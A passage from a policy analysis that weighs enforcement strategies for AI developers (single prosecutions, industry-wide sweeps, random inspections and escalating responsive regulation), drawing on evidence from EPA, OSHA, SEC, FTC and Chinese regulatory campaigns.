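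Only 42 percent of respondents recognised the case from their own industry when the interviewer described it. Although 89 percent could recall some company paying a fine for an environmental violation, they were vague about how common and how large such fines were. The typical respondent could think of eight fines anywhere in the country over the past year or two, whereas Louisiana alone had fined 31 companies in one year. Among those who guessed the fine in the case from their industry, 68 percent guessed about ten times too low.

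Even so, 63 percent said that news of a penalty elsewhere had at some point led them to act. Most of them had reviewed their existing programmes, and 32 percent of all respondents had installed new equipment. Firms that could describe specific cases were more likely to have acted. But Thornton and colleagues found little sign that those firms acted because they thought punishment more likely, which is how deterrence is supposed to work. They suggest that most of these firms already intended to comply, and that a penalty elsewhere reminded them to check their compliance and reassured them that competitors who cheated would not get away with it. Consistent with this, 85 percent thought the penalty in their industry's case was reasonable.

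The survey has weaknesses. Worried managers may remember more cases, so remembering cases may not be what led firms to act. The question about action also covered any penalty a firm had ever heard of, not only the case it had been asked about. Thornton and colleagues discuss these problems and estimate that between 10 and 20 percent of firms responded to that case.

The surveyed facilities responded much less than the paper mills, where violations fell by two-thirds. Differences in size and contact with the regulator may explain this. About 70 percent of the surveyed facilities had fewer than 100 employees, while the paper mills were large plants that dealt with the same regulator every year. Large firms in the survey were also more likely to have acted.

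Every large AI developer will have read the complaint by the morning after it is filed, but managers may still decide that the case has nothing to do with them. Thornton and colleagues, citing earlier work, raise this possibility because the punished firm may differ from its peers in many ways. A case about a dramatic accident is especially easy to dismiss, because other developers can tell themselves that their own models have never broken into anything. A finding that a company promised a particular test and did not run it would be harder to dismiss, since other developers have made similar promises.

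### The EPA's first prosecutions

Thornton and colleagues warn that their survey reveals little about new regulatory programmes, where example cases may well achieve more. By 2000, American firms had been subject to environmental enforcement for over 25 years. Today's AI regulators are closer to the EPA's position in its first year.

The Environmental Protection Agency opened in December 1970, and its first administrator, William Ruckelshaus, wanted to show quickly that it would act against powerful polluters. Within weeks it gave Atlanta, Cleveland and Detroit 180 days to stop their sewage from violating water-quality standards or face court action. It also asked the Justice Department to sue Jones & Laughlin Steel over cyanide discharges into the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland. These were difficult targets, and the publicity established the agency as a serious enforcer.

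The practical results were mixed. No city can build a sewage works in 180 days. The federal government sued Detroit over its sewage in 1977, and a court supervised the city's system until 2013. Atlanta and other cities also needed money, and much of it came from the Clean Water Act, which Congress passed over President Nixon's veto in October 1972. The act authorised $18 billion in grants for sewage works, required a permit for each discharge and introduced civil penalties of up to $10,000 a day. The permits and grants did so much to improve water quality in later years that nobody can say how much the first prosecutions contributed. The prosecutions probably helped the agency's reputation more than they helped any city treat its sewage.

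Large companies also have political allies who can weaken enforcement. In 1971 the government won a court order that stopped Armco Steel from discharging toxic waste into the Houston Ship Channel. The company's president complained to the White House, and the government then agreed to a settlement that gave Armco more time. Other companies could conclude that political pressure would help them more than treating their waste. Shimshack and Ward (2019) count pressure from communities, industry and politicians among the substantial indirect costs of imposing sanctions.

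Politics can also influence which firm a regulator picks. If developers believe that an attorney general sued a company because it was unpopular, or because an election was near, they'll conclude that they should avoid being unpopular, but they may not change their estimate of what happens to a firm that skips a test. One protection is to choose firms by a rule that officials cannot bend. The EPA's routine inspections of paper mills worked this way, since the Supreme Court required "neutral selection", based on geography and the time since the last visit. An AI regulator could order Kleiman's list by the amount of computation each developer used for training. It would then start with the largest developer, which may not be the worst offender.

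### Does an unpunished violation spread?

If punishing one firm deters others, letting a firm off might encourage them. In *Evidence on Contagion in Earnings Management*, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal (2015) tested whether firms were more likely to start inflating their profits after another firm in the same industry or metropolitan area published a restatement, which is a listed company's correction of its past accounts. The study covered 2,376 restatements from 1997 to 2008 that corrected inflated profits.

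One study estimated that a firm was about 15 percent more likely to begin manipulating its accounts in 1997–99, and 11 percent more likely in 2000–02, if its industry had many recent restatements rather than few. Firms tended to copy the same kind of accounting trick. But the practice did not spread when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, had taken action against the restating company, or when its shareholders had sued.

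The pattern also disappeared in 2003–05, just after Congress tightened the rules with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It returned within industries in 2006–08, which Kedia and colleagues attribute to the new law becoming less of a deterrent.

This result, which would strongly support prosecuting early and visibly, has not held up well. *Do Cohort Restatements Generate Contagion?* (Lewis-Western, Seidel and Wilkins, 2026) reproduced it but found that it depended on how the original study had measured its key variables. With better measurement, the paper found that firms manipulated their accounts at the same time as the restating company and became more careful after the restatement. If the bad practice doesn't generally spread, the finding that the SEC stops it from spreading loses most of its value.

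Two other studies still point towards deterrence. Ivanova (2016) found that companies sharing a director with a firm under SEC investigation manipulated their earnings less once the investigation began. Kedia and Rajgopal, in *Do the SEC's Enforcement Preferences Affect Corporate Misconduct?*, found that firms closer to the SEC's offices, or in areas with more past enforcement, restated their accounts less often. Ivanova's evidence is more persuasive, because firms near an SEC office may also differ in other ways. Shared directors could see what an investigation demanded of one company and apply what they learned at another. AI developers share investors, and staff often move between them, so lessons from an investigation probably spread in a similar way.

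### What changes when there are only a dozen firms

Perhaps a dozen companies build the most capable AI models, so the figure of 210 inspections would be much lower in this industry. If a case against one developer changed the behavior of each of the other eleven three-quarters as much as a direct inspection would, it would be worth about eight inspections. That could still justify a press release, but it might not justify a lawsuit that occupies most of the regulator's lawyers for two years, when the same people could have examined all eleven developers directly.

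The paper-mill result applies better to AI, at least in the number of firms. Twenty-three authorities regulated the 217 mills, an average of about nine each. So the large effect on other mills appeared in groups about the size of the AI industry, among firms that could easily follow what their regulator did. The main uncertainty is how consistent the effect would be. Shimshack and Ward's estimates for individual cases ranged from a 31 to a 75 percent reduction, and an AI regulator will have only one or two cases to learn from.

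Kleiman's list is also more practical when it is short, because a chain of twelve is easier to follow than a chain of thousands. But a dozen developers with different products and business models are less interchangeable than the model assumes, and one developer that refuses to comply can tie up all the regulator's staff. The effect on the target also matters much more with AI developers. In Johnson's study, the publicised employer was one workplace among millions, so nearly all the benefit came from its neighbours. A leading AI developer may account for a large share of the industry's risk, and a case that makes it safer could be worthwhile even if no competitor notices.

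Unlike AI developers, the mills already knew how to comply. They usually discharged far less than their permits allowed, and Shimshack and Ward attribute violations to choices about production, maintenance and staff attention. A manager who heard about a neighbour's fine could fix a leaking pipe the same week. A developer without a reliable test for a dangerous capability can't respond so quickly, however worried it is. What it can learn from another company's prosecution depends on what the regulator publishes at the end. Other developers can build the right evaluation if a judgment explains which one the company should have run and why its own fell short, but they learn only the amount paid from a settlement with no published findings.

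## Does checking a whole industry at once work better?

There are only about a dozen leading developers, so a regulator can put the same question to all of them in the same month, rather than checking one and hoping the others comply. Such a sweep raises every firm's chance of being checked. If officials can examine two of twelve developers a year, chosen at random, a developer that skips an evaluation has a one-in-six chance of being examined that year. In a sweep it is certain to be examined, although officials may still miss the violation.

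A sweep also treats competitors alike, so complying doesn't put a developer at a disadvantage to its rivals, and officials don't have to justify singling out one company.

A new regulator may most need to learn what normal practice looks like. An official reading a single risk assessment has little to judge it by. After reading assessments from twelve developers, the official might see that ten tested whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon and two did not, and could ask those two why without any training in biology. Comparison can't reveal a weakness that all twelve share, because a poor test that every developer uses will look like the standard.

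### What random inspections achieved

The best evidence on how a check affects the firm being checked comes from workplace safety. Inspectors usually go where injuries are high or an accident has just happened, and many of those workplaces would have improved the next year anyway. AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), from a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, warns that ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected firms can therefore be highly inaccurate.

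California's workplace-safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some of its inspections at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 workplaces picked for these inspections with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected workplaces had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower compensation costs. The study found no effect on jobs, wages, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival. With 818 workplaces, it could have missed a small effect, but its results don't support the claim that inspections destroy jobs.

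The uninspected workplaces faced the same risk of a random visit, so any effect of the threat alone would have reached both groups and cancelled out. The 9 percent is therefore the effect of the visit itself. Unlike a news story about another company's fine, an inspection identifies the hazards in an employer's own workplace and requires the employer to fix them.

A larger study of federal OSHA inspections found an effect of the same size. OSHA had randomly allocated some inspections within a programme for the most dangerous workplaces outside construction, whose injury rates were two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over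 the next five years, a 9 percent reduction. A typical workplace in the programme would therefore have had about 27 serious injuries in that time without an inspection.

The same study estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to predict where inspections would prevent the most. Inspecting the workplaces where the model predicted the most injuries would have done nearly as well. Targeting matters so much because OSHA can visit so few of the roughly 8 million workplaces it is responsible for, as Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) explains. A simpler method, choosing firms by the injuries they report, works badly. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, it sends inspectors to many firms that follow every rule and misses firms that hide their injuries.

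An AI regulator that can visit every developer hardly needs to choose among them, but it still has to choose what to inspect at each one. OSHA's researchers could train their model on years of injury records, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes, so officials will have to use their judgment to decide which tests and models to examine.

### Why the effect of a crackdown fades

In 1990, the American criminologist Lawrence Sherman reviewed 18 case studies of police crackdowns, which are sudden increases in police presence, penalties or threats of arrest, aimed at one offence or one place. Fifteen of the crackdowns deterred offenders at first, but only two had long-term effects. In most of the longer crackdowns the effect soon began to shrink, sometimes while the police were still at full strength. Sherman attributed this to people overestimating their chance of arrest when a crackdown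 begins and then learning from experience that it is lower.

Deterrence can also continue after a crackdown ends. Some of it remained in all five case studies that had data from afterward, and in two of them it lasted longer than the crackdown had. Sherman therefore recommended short crackdowns that move from target to target, so that the police benefit from the remaining deterrence in several places at once.

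Later experiments give this idea only partial support. *Foot Patrol in Violent Crime Hot Spots* (2012) revisited an experiment in Philadelphia and found that 22-week patrols lost some of their effect while they were still running, but 12-week patrols did not. Neither had a measurable deterrent effect after it ended. In *Sweet Spots of Residual Deterrence*, Barnes, Williams and colleagues randomly assigned patrols each day among 15 high-crime places over 248 days. They found that police benefited most from leftover deterrence by staying away for only four days.

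In Kleiman's model, a temporary increase in staff had a lasting effect only because the regulator kept one case team afterwards and everyone knew it. When police go elsewhere after a crackdown, people have no such reason to expect continued enforcement.

The effects of the workplace inspections lasted much longer, with fewer injuries over five years. One likely reason is that an employer who has fitted a guard to a machine leaves it there after the fear of inspectors wears off. An AI developer that responds to a sweep by building an incident log or hiring evaluators will probably keep them too, but one that hurriedly writes a policy document has little to keep. Even good tests become outdated as models change, so a regulator would have to repeat the sweep, preferably without announcing the date.

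### Three sweeps by the American financial regulator

The Securities and Exchange Commission has tried three kinds of sweep since 2013, and its commissioners have argued about them in public.

| Sweep | Targets | Money | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late ownership reports, 2014 | 34 people and companies, of which 33 settled | $2.6 million in penalties | $79,000 |
| Expensive fund shares, 2018–19 | 79 investment advisers in the first settlement | More than $125 million returned to clients | $1.6 million |
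| Unrecorded messages, from fiscal year 2022 | 95 enforcement actions | $2.3 billion in penalties | $24 million |

The first grew out of a theory about policing, which holds that when nobody repairs a broken window, passers-by conclude that nobody cares, and more windows get broken. In October 2013 the commission's chair, Mary Jo White, applied this to finance in *Remarks at the Securities Enforcement Forum*, arguing that overlooked minor violations lead to bigger ones and teach people to treat the law as a set of "toothless guidelines". The following September the commission charged 28 directors, officers and large shareholders with failing to report their holdings and trades promptly, and six companies over related failures (SEC, 2014). Some of these reports are due within two business days. Morgan Lewis' *SEC Targets Corporate Insiders* (2014) puts the individual penalties at $25,000 to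 $150,000.

Lateness is easy to prove because the trade and the report are both dated. Michael Piwowar, a Republican commissioner, thought such cases would distract the agency. "If every rule is a priority, then no rule is a priority," he said, according to Reuters' *SECs Piwowar takes a swing at broken windows enforcement policy*. He also objected to settlements that create new legal requirements without the public consultation that rule-making involves, according to SEC Actions' *SEC Commissioner Piwowar On Enforcement Policy*. Peirce, another Republican commissioner, added in the speech *Broken Windows* (2019) that a yearly total of cases reveals very little because every case is different. White's theory predicts less fraud, and counting late filers can't test that prediction.

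The second sweep relied on firms reporting themselves. Many investment advisers had put clients into mutual fund shares that carried an extra fee, when cheaper shares in the same fund were available, without properly disclosing the conflict of interest. In February 2018 the SEC's enforcement staff offered to recommend no fine for advisers that came forward and repaid their clients. Mayer Brown's *SEC Settles Charges with 79 Self-Reporting Advisers* (2019) explains that the staff would also leave out some related charges, such as failing to adopt adequate compliance policies, even where the facts supported them. The SEC (2019) announced the first 79 settlements a little over a year later. Vedder Price's *SEC Settles Additional Share Class Selection Actions* describes a later round, which included a firm that had not come forward.

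This design is attractive for a small agency because firms look for violations themselves and the money goes to the people who lost it, but it depends on firms recognising what they did wrong. ThinkAdvisor's *Reg BI Footnote Justifies Pausing SEC Share Class Disclosure Initiative* (2019) argued that the initiative had taken advisers by surprise. More than 18 months after it began, the commission's examiners were still finding the same problem, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC continues to see problems with advisers selecting too-expensive share classes* (2019). The sweep recovered a lot of money, but many firms either missed or ignored the warning.

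The third sweep cost its targets by far the most. Financial firms must keep their employees' business messages, but many employees had been using private phones and messaging apps that their firms did not record.

The argument over this sweep became sharpest in September 2024, with the case of the investment bank Qatalyst. The firm had a history of disciplining employees who broke its messaging policy, but the commission found its monitoring insufficient because the firm had not ensured that employees "always" followed the policy. The order did not explain what more the firm should have done (Morgan Lewis, *The SEC's Recent Off-Channel Communications Settlements Create More Uncertainty*, 2024). Two commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. They wrote that the commission was confusing reasonableness with perfection (Radical Compliance, *Another Take on Messaging Apps*) and that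 firms did not appear to have "an achievable path to compliance" (quoted in Milbank, *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss*, 2026).

Sixteen firms that settled early also complained that the sweep treated competitors unequally, saying that firms caught later had received milder terms. The commission refused to change their orders in April 2025, with Peirce dissenting, according to the Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC Denies Motion to Amend and Stay Settled Orders Over Off-Channel Communications*. A sweep that takes three years is in effect a series of prosecutions, and the terms can shift as the staff change their minds.

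The SEC (2026) has since disowned the sweep. In April 2026 it described the 95 actions as a misallocation of resources that had identified no direct harm to investors, and blamed a "bias for volume". A month earlier Uyeda had told investment advisers that the agency would no longer prioritise stand-alone cases of this kind, as Nicodemus (2026) reported. This criticism comes largely from people who opposed the sweep at the time. Lawyers described their own experience differently, and Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* credits the sweep with stronger efforts to keep records. The test of direct harm is also a little unfair to record-keeping rules, because a missing message seldom harms investors by itself, but an investigator may need it to prove a fraud that does.

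AI regulators will face the same difficulty with incident logs. A gap in a log doesn't injure anyone, but without the log nobody may ever learn what a model did. The stronger criticism of the messaging sweep is that it imposed $2.3 billion in penalties without producing a clear account of what a good system looks like.

### Toilet seats and factory injuries

OSHA shows how safety enforcement can end up focusing on minor violations. It opened in April 1971 under a law that required it to adopt existing industry standards quickly, and within weeks it had made more than 4,000 of them binding. Trade bodies had written many of these as voluntary advice. Some specified the shape of toilet seats or how high to hang a fire extinguisher. Inspectors had to issue a citation for any violation they saw and could not visit just to give advice. In the early years, they classed nearly all cited violations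 as non-serious, and the typical fine for one was a few tens of dollars.

The agency dropped about 900 of its pettiest rules in 1978, but by then it had become a standard example of bad regulation. It is the main target of *Going by the Book* (1982), by Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan. They argued that any general rule will be unreasonable in some of the places it covers, and that inspectors who apply it to the letter everywhere lose the goodwill of firms that meant to comply. Managers in such firms, they said, learn to do the minimum, contest citations and tell inspectors nothing they don't have to. Bardach and Kagan preferred an inspector who overlooks a trivial breach in exchange for work on a serious hazard. They accepted that strict enforcement protected the public against lazy or captured officials and against firms that would exploit any leniency, but they objected to treating every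 firm as if it would exploit leniency.

Early studies found only weak evidence that OSHA reduced injuries. The economist Robert Smith compared factories that OSHA inspected early in the year with factories it inspected late, and in 1979 reported that inspections in 1973 had reduced injuries by about 16 percent. His estimate for 1974 was about 5 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. The economist Kip Viscusi studied whole industries between 1972 and 1975 and detected no effect. Inspections were rare and fines were tiny, so the expected penalty was small. Many accidents also involved no breach of any standard, as when a worker slipped or lifted something badly, so perfect compliance would not have prevented them.

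The later studies used random selection and concentrated on dangerous workplaces, so they could detect an effect that the early studies would have missed. The later finding of 9 percent therefore doesn't prove that OSHA learned to look for more serious hazards, though that may be part of the explanation.

### Sweeps of AI companies

In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, announced cases against five companies under the name Operation AI Comply. It was a sweep mainly in how the FTC publicized it, because the companies had not all broken the same obligation. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* notes that FTC staff described three of the cases as a familiar kind of fraud, the deceptive business opportunity. A fourth concerned DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". In early 2025 the FTC finalized its order requiring DoNotPay to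 pay $193,000 and stop making claims it couldn't support.

The last company, Rytr, sold a writing assistant that could produce customer reviews from very little input. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them. The FTC argued that the feature had almost no legitimate use, and in December 2024 Rytr accepted an order that banned it from offering any such service. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* records that two Republican commissioners dissented. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, objected to treating a tool as illegal because of what its users might do with it.

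Ferguson then became chair. On 22 December 2025 the FTC cancelled the order, saying that the facts it had alleged against Rytr broke no law and that the order burdened innovation without helping consumers, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports. Only two of the agency's five seats were filled at the time, both by Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). The case that relied on a new theory about AI tools lasted about a year. Companies can learn something from Operation AI Comply about lying about their products, but little about what they may build beyond the fact that it depends on who runs the FTC.

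China's sweeps are much larger. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has run a campaign against AI misuse each spring since 2025. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) describes the second, a four-month campaign against disinformation and harm to children. The campaign also covered whether large models were registered, how well their developers reviewed them for safety, and how secure their training data was.

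| Phase | AI products, sites or apps dealt with | Items removed | Accounts penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first phase | 3,500 | 960,000 | 3,700 |
| 2026, first phase | 14,000 | 6 million | 26,000 |
| 2026, second phase | 2,400 | 5.6 million | 49,000 |

The 2025 figures come from Jiang (2025), in *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products*, and the last row from Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Between the first phases of the two years, the number of products rose fourfold and the number of removed items sixfold. Misuse may have grown, officials may have looked harder, or more people may have been using AI, but the totals can't distinguish between these explanations. The totals also depend on who counts. A week before the national 2025 figures appeared, TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025)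 reported that Shanghai alone had removed 820,000 posts, which would be 85 percent of the national total if both offices counted the same way.

The more interesting work looks less like a sweep. According to the regulator's notice on the first phase of 2026, officials in Zhejiang province told companies to rerun their tests frequently and check the safety of their training material. DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, added software to detect planted samples in its data. In the second phase, Zhejiang gave its main platforms compliance advice tailored to each firm, and the notice on that phase reserves warnings, fines, removal from app stores and closure for services that refuse to correct their faults. These steps change what companies can do, but the regulator publishes no measure of whether they worked, and the companies had a strong incentive to describe themselves as diligent.

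### What a sweep costs when there are a dozen firms

Officials under pressure to show results will be drawn to breaches they can count. Under California's law, one person could check in an afternoon whether every large developer has put a safety framework online. A team might need several weeks to find out whether a developer's test would detect a dangerous model, and experts might still disagree about the answer. A sweep for missing frameworks is worth doing once, since the state has no promises to enforce against a developer that hasn't published one. Repeating it every year would mostly encourage developers to keep their documents in order.

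A narrow sweep can go deeper. The regulator could ask all twelve developers for the complete record of a single evaluation, including the failed runs, who read the results and any decision that changed because of them. It could then compare the answers, and a developer that had never run the evaluation would have little to send.

Even a narrow sweep takes specialists away from other work. Suppose a proper check occupies three officials for a month at each of twelve developers. That adds up to 36 months of staff time, or three people working for a year. If each developer also assigns five safety staff to the check for that month, the industry loses another 60 months, or five people for a year. That seems a reasonable use of time to find out whether a dozen companies have tested for their worst risks, but it is too much just to find out whether they all use the right template. The European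 Union's August 2026 requests went to more than twice as many firms.

A sweep may do the most harm after it ends. Suppose it finds six of the twelve developers in violation, and the regulator still has only one case team. With the figures used earlier, a penalty of 100 and a gain of 30 from violating, each of the six faces an expected penalty of about 17, which is less than the gain, so none has a reason to stop. Before the sweep, they could only guess how many others were violating. If the regulator publishes the result and then does nothing for a year, it shows them that their numbers protect them. It would do better to give all six a deadline to fix the violation and to announce in advance which of those that miss it will face the first case.

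## Does it pay to start with advice and escalate only when it fails?

A regulator that gives six developers a deadline, and says in advance which latecomer it will prosecute first, is using a simple form of cooperative escalation. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out the full version in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), arguing that officials should ease off once a firm cooperates, as well as get tougher when it doesn't. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls this arguably the most influential model of regulatory enforcement in recent years.

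### The steps of the pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite drew the steps as a pyramid, in which the width of each layer shows how much of the regulator's work happens there. Suppose a developer skips a test its safety framework promises. Officials first explain what the test should cover and agree a date for it. If the developer misses that date, they send a formal warning. A developer that ignores the warning receives a civil fine, and one that still refuses faces criminal prosecution. After that, the regulator suspends the firm's licence to operate, and finally revokes it. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires developers to hold a licence or makes these violations crimes, so the nearest equivalent to the last step is the European Commission's power to take a model off the market.

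Starting with advice saves money. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, says that a mining inspectorate that prefers punishment will spend more time in court than in mines. He also thought regulators had to rely heavily on persuasion wherever technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, which is true of AI.

Braithwaite interviewed executives and watched inspections in several industries, including coal mining and nursing homes. He concluded that most managers care about profit at some moments and about doing the right thing at others. A regulator that only persuades will fail when managers put profit first, but one that treats a conscientious manager as a cheat may lead that manager to stop trying.

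Inspectors also learn more when they are friendly. Ayres and Braithwaite describe mine safety directors and heads of nursing who took an inspector aside, explained that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and pointed to the files that proved it, because they wanted the inspector to insist on the repair. A head of AI safety who has lost an argument about a launch date might do the same, but probably not with an official collecting evidence for a lawsuit. Ayres and Braithwaite also argue that people talk partly because they fear punishment, so an agency that never punishes anyone would learn less.

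A separate pyramid applies to whole industries. It starts with self-regulation and moves up to "enforced self-regulation", in which each firm writes its own rules, a public body approves them, and the state punishes violations. If that fails, the state writes the rules itself. SB 53 is close to enforced self-regulation, except that no public body approves the firms' rules.

### Why a selfish firm might cooperate

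The political scientist John Scholz reached a similar conclusion without assuming that managers have a conscience. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz 1984) describes a game in which a firm decides each year whether to comply in good faith or evade the rules, while the agency decides whether to be flexible or strict. The game's figures are illustrative, though Scholz drew some from two pollution cases in California.

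| | Flexible agency | Strict agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | Firm pays $2 million, pollution falls by 100 tons | Firm pays $4 million, pollution falls by 125 tons |
| **Firm evades** | Firm pays $1 million, pollution falls by 50 tons | Firm pays $3 million, pollution falls by 75 tons |

If the firm and the agency meet only once, evading is cheaper for the firm whatever the agency does, and the agency removes more pollution by being strict whatever the firm does. So the firm evades, the agency is strict, and the public gets a 75-ton reduction for $3 million when it could have had 100 tons for $2 million. This is the prisoner's dilemma from game theory.

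Something similar happened in California, where one company persuaded its local agency to accept a production change that cut emissions by more than the legally required equipment would have, at a much lower cost. In another district, a company fought a similar rule for years and then installed the smallest device the law allowed. Even while cooperating, the first company and its agency were nervous. The company reported its progress in formal letters, but the agency would discuss them only unofficially, by telephone.

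Cooperation becomes possible if the firm and the agency deal with each other every year and the agency plays "tit for tat". The agency starts out flexible, then each year treats the firm according to what the firm did the year before. Suppose the firm treats a $1 cost next year as equivalent to 80 cents today, roughly what Scholz assumed for an average company. Evading for one year saves it $1 million. The agency is strict the next year, so returning to compliance costs the firm $4 million instead of $2 million. That extra $2 million is equivalent to $1.6 million today, more than the firm saved. Evading is worthwhile only for a firm that discounts next year's costs by more than half.

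The agency also has to forgive the firm once it complies again. While the agency is strict, the firm pays $3 million if it evades and $4 million if it complies, so it will spend the extra $1 million only if it expects the agency to become flexible again the following year.

This argument assumes the agency discovers each evasion by the end of the year. If the agency might miss one completely, the firm multiplies the $1.6 million by the chance of detection, and evading pays whenever that chance is below 62.5 percent. A regulator that can't tell a thorough evaluation from a poor one could easily fall short of that figure.

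Starting with advice also requires firms to care how the regulator will treat them in the future. A developer that is running out of money, or believes its next model will decide who wins the market, may hardly care how a regulator treats it next year. Frequent model releases help by shortening the wait until the firm next deals with the regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion fails with a profit-maximising firm that the regulator will never meet again, such as a foreign company committing a one-off customs offence.

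The firm needs to trust the agency too. Scholz notes that agencies under public pressure after a catastrophe tend to crack down on all firms, including those that had done more than the law required. An attorney general also can't promise a cooperative developer that the next attorney general will take its cooperation into account.

Finally, the threat of punishment has to be believable. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, thought that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule and 5 percent would try to evade it. The other 75 percent would probably comply, but only if they saw a convincing threat to punish that 5 percent. These figures were an administrator's impression, and nobody has comparable ones for AI developers.

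### What escalation saved the EPA

Scholz's argument is theoretical, but economists have since estimated what escalation is worth in practice. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) studies how the EPA enforces American air-pollution law. The agency treats plants more harshly as their records worsen, much as Harrington had proposed. A plant with serious or repeated violations becomes a "high priority violator" and faces closer scrutiny and higher fines until it fixes them.

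Blundell and colleagues give the example of a large oil refinery in Texas. In 2011, after a period of minor violations, a closed valve that should have been open caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals, and the refinery became a high priority violator. When it had another minor release in 2012, the fine was double what it had been for the same kind of release before. The refinery then made two investments in pollution control, including much better monitoring equipment, and returned to normal treatment in 2013.

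The study used records of inspections, fines, violations and investments from 2007 to 2013, with more than 2.3 million observations, each covering one plant for one quarter. In an average quarter, inspectors visited about 9 percent of plants in compliance, 27 percent of ordinary violators and 43 percent of high-priority violators.

These differences alone can't show that escalation works, because worse plants attract more inspections under almost any system. So Blundell and colleagues modeled how a plant in violation decides each quarter whether to spend money on pollution control or wait. Waiting saves money now but makes future inspections, fines and high-priority status more likely. The researchers first used the records to estimate how regulators treat plants with different histories. They then worked out what investment, inspections, fines and the status itself must cost plants to explain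 when the plants invested. They allowed these costs to vary from plant to plant, since a regulator rarely knows how expensive a repair will be.

They used these estimates to simulate an EPA that ignored a plant's history when it set fines. If total fines stayed the same, pollution damage would rise by 164 percent. To keep the damage constant without escalation, the agency would have to raise total fines by 519 percent. In an earlier draft, they also found that making fines escalate more steeply would have changed little.

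A small example in Blundell and colleagues' appendix explains where the savings come from. It is algebraic, so the numbers here are invented. A plant has one violation in the first year and can spend $80,000 on a repair with an 80 percent chance of success. There is a 50 percent chance of a new violation in the second year, whatever the plant does. Inspectors see everything. The regulator could use any of three policies, each with the lowest fine that makes the repair worthwhile:

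| Policy | Fine needed | Expected fines for a plant that pays for the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fine every outstanding violation, each year | $100,000 | $170,000 |
| Fine only a plant with two outstanding violations | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Fine only a plant that didn't attempt the repair | $80,000 | $0 |

Under the first policy, the repair saves the plant an expected $80,000 (80 percent of $100,000) in the second year, which is exactly what the repair costs. But the plant also pays $100,000 in the first year, before it could have fixed anything, and an expected $70,000 in the second. The second policy fines the plant only when violations accumulate. The repair lowers the chance of having two at once from 50 percent to 10 percent, so a fine of $200,000 is enough, and the expected fine after a repair is only $20,000. The third policy uses the plant's history, so a plant that tries to fix the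 problem pays no fine even if the repair fails, while one that does nothing pays $80,000.

All three policies get the plant to make the repair, but they differ in how many fines the regulator has to impose. Each fine takes staff time and may provoke a dispute. The third policy is attractive for AI because a developer that builds a serious test and gets a poor result has behaved better than one that never ran a test. But the regulator has to recognise an honest attempt, which is harder with AI than at a refinery, where an inspector can see whether the company has bought a new scrubber. An AI developer could spend $80,000 on an evaluation designed to find nothing.

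The study itself also has limits. The EPA's records don't list investments, so Blundell and colleagues inferred most of them from notes that a violation had been resolved. When they checked plants in Texas against state records, they found a new pollution-control device within a year for only 45 percent of the inferred investments. Some of the rest may have been changes that needed no new device. The simulation also assumes that regulators would keep inspecting as before if fines stopped escalating.

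More importantly, even at its lowest step, the EPA inspects compliant plants and can fine them for a first violation. The study is therefore strong evidence for treating firms according to their record, but it provides little evidence about whether a regulator should start with advice.

### Do regulators escalate, and do firms notice?

Few researchers have tested the pyramid as a whole. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020) describes a review that narrowed more than 1,000 journal articles citing Ayres and Braithwaite's book down to 30.

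The most direct test is an Australian study, *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (2009), in which Nielsen and Parker asked businesses how a regulator had reacted to them during an investigation and how they had responded. They found little sign of tit for tat. Where it did occur, limited evidence suggested that it improved firms' behaviour but not their attitude to compliance. They also looked for a more conciliatory style based on restorative justice, which aims to repair harm through discussion, and found that it had a clearer effect on attitudes but none on behaviour.

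These results fit poorly with a theory that predicts both. They are also hard to interpret, because regulators rarely use the strategy and researchers therefore have few cases to study.

A second paper from the same survey, *The Fels Effect* (Parker and Nielsen, 2011), is more encouraging. It examined what 999 large Australian businesses thought of the country's competition and consumer regulator in 2004 and 2005. The regulator's former chair, Allan Fels, was famous for publicising cases. Some lawyers complained that he punished cooperative companies to generate headlines, and one said that prosecuting a company with a compliance system for a minor breach had discouraged others from complying.

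Businesses that saw the regulator as a threat managed compliance somewhat better. Those that saw it as both strong and fair did better still, and also had better attitudes. But only a minority saw it that way, and Parker and Nielsen thought a company's resources and management style probably mattered more than its opinion of the regulator. The survey also can't show what caused what, because a company that complies well is likely to have had pleasant dealings with the regulator and to call it fair for that reason.

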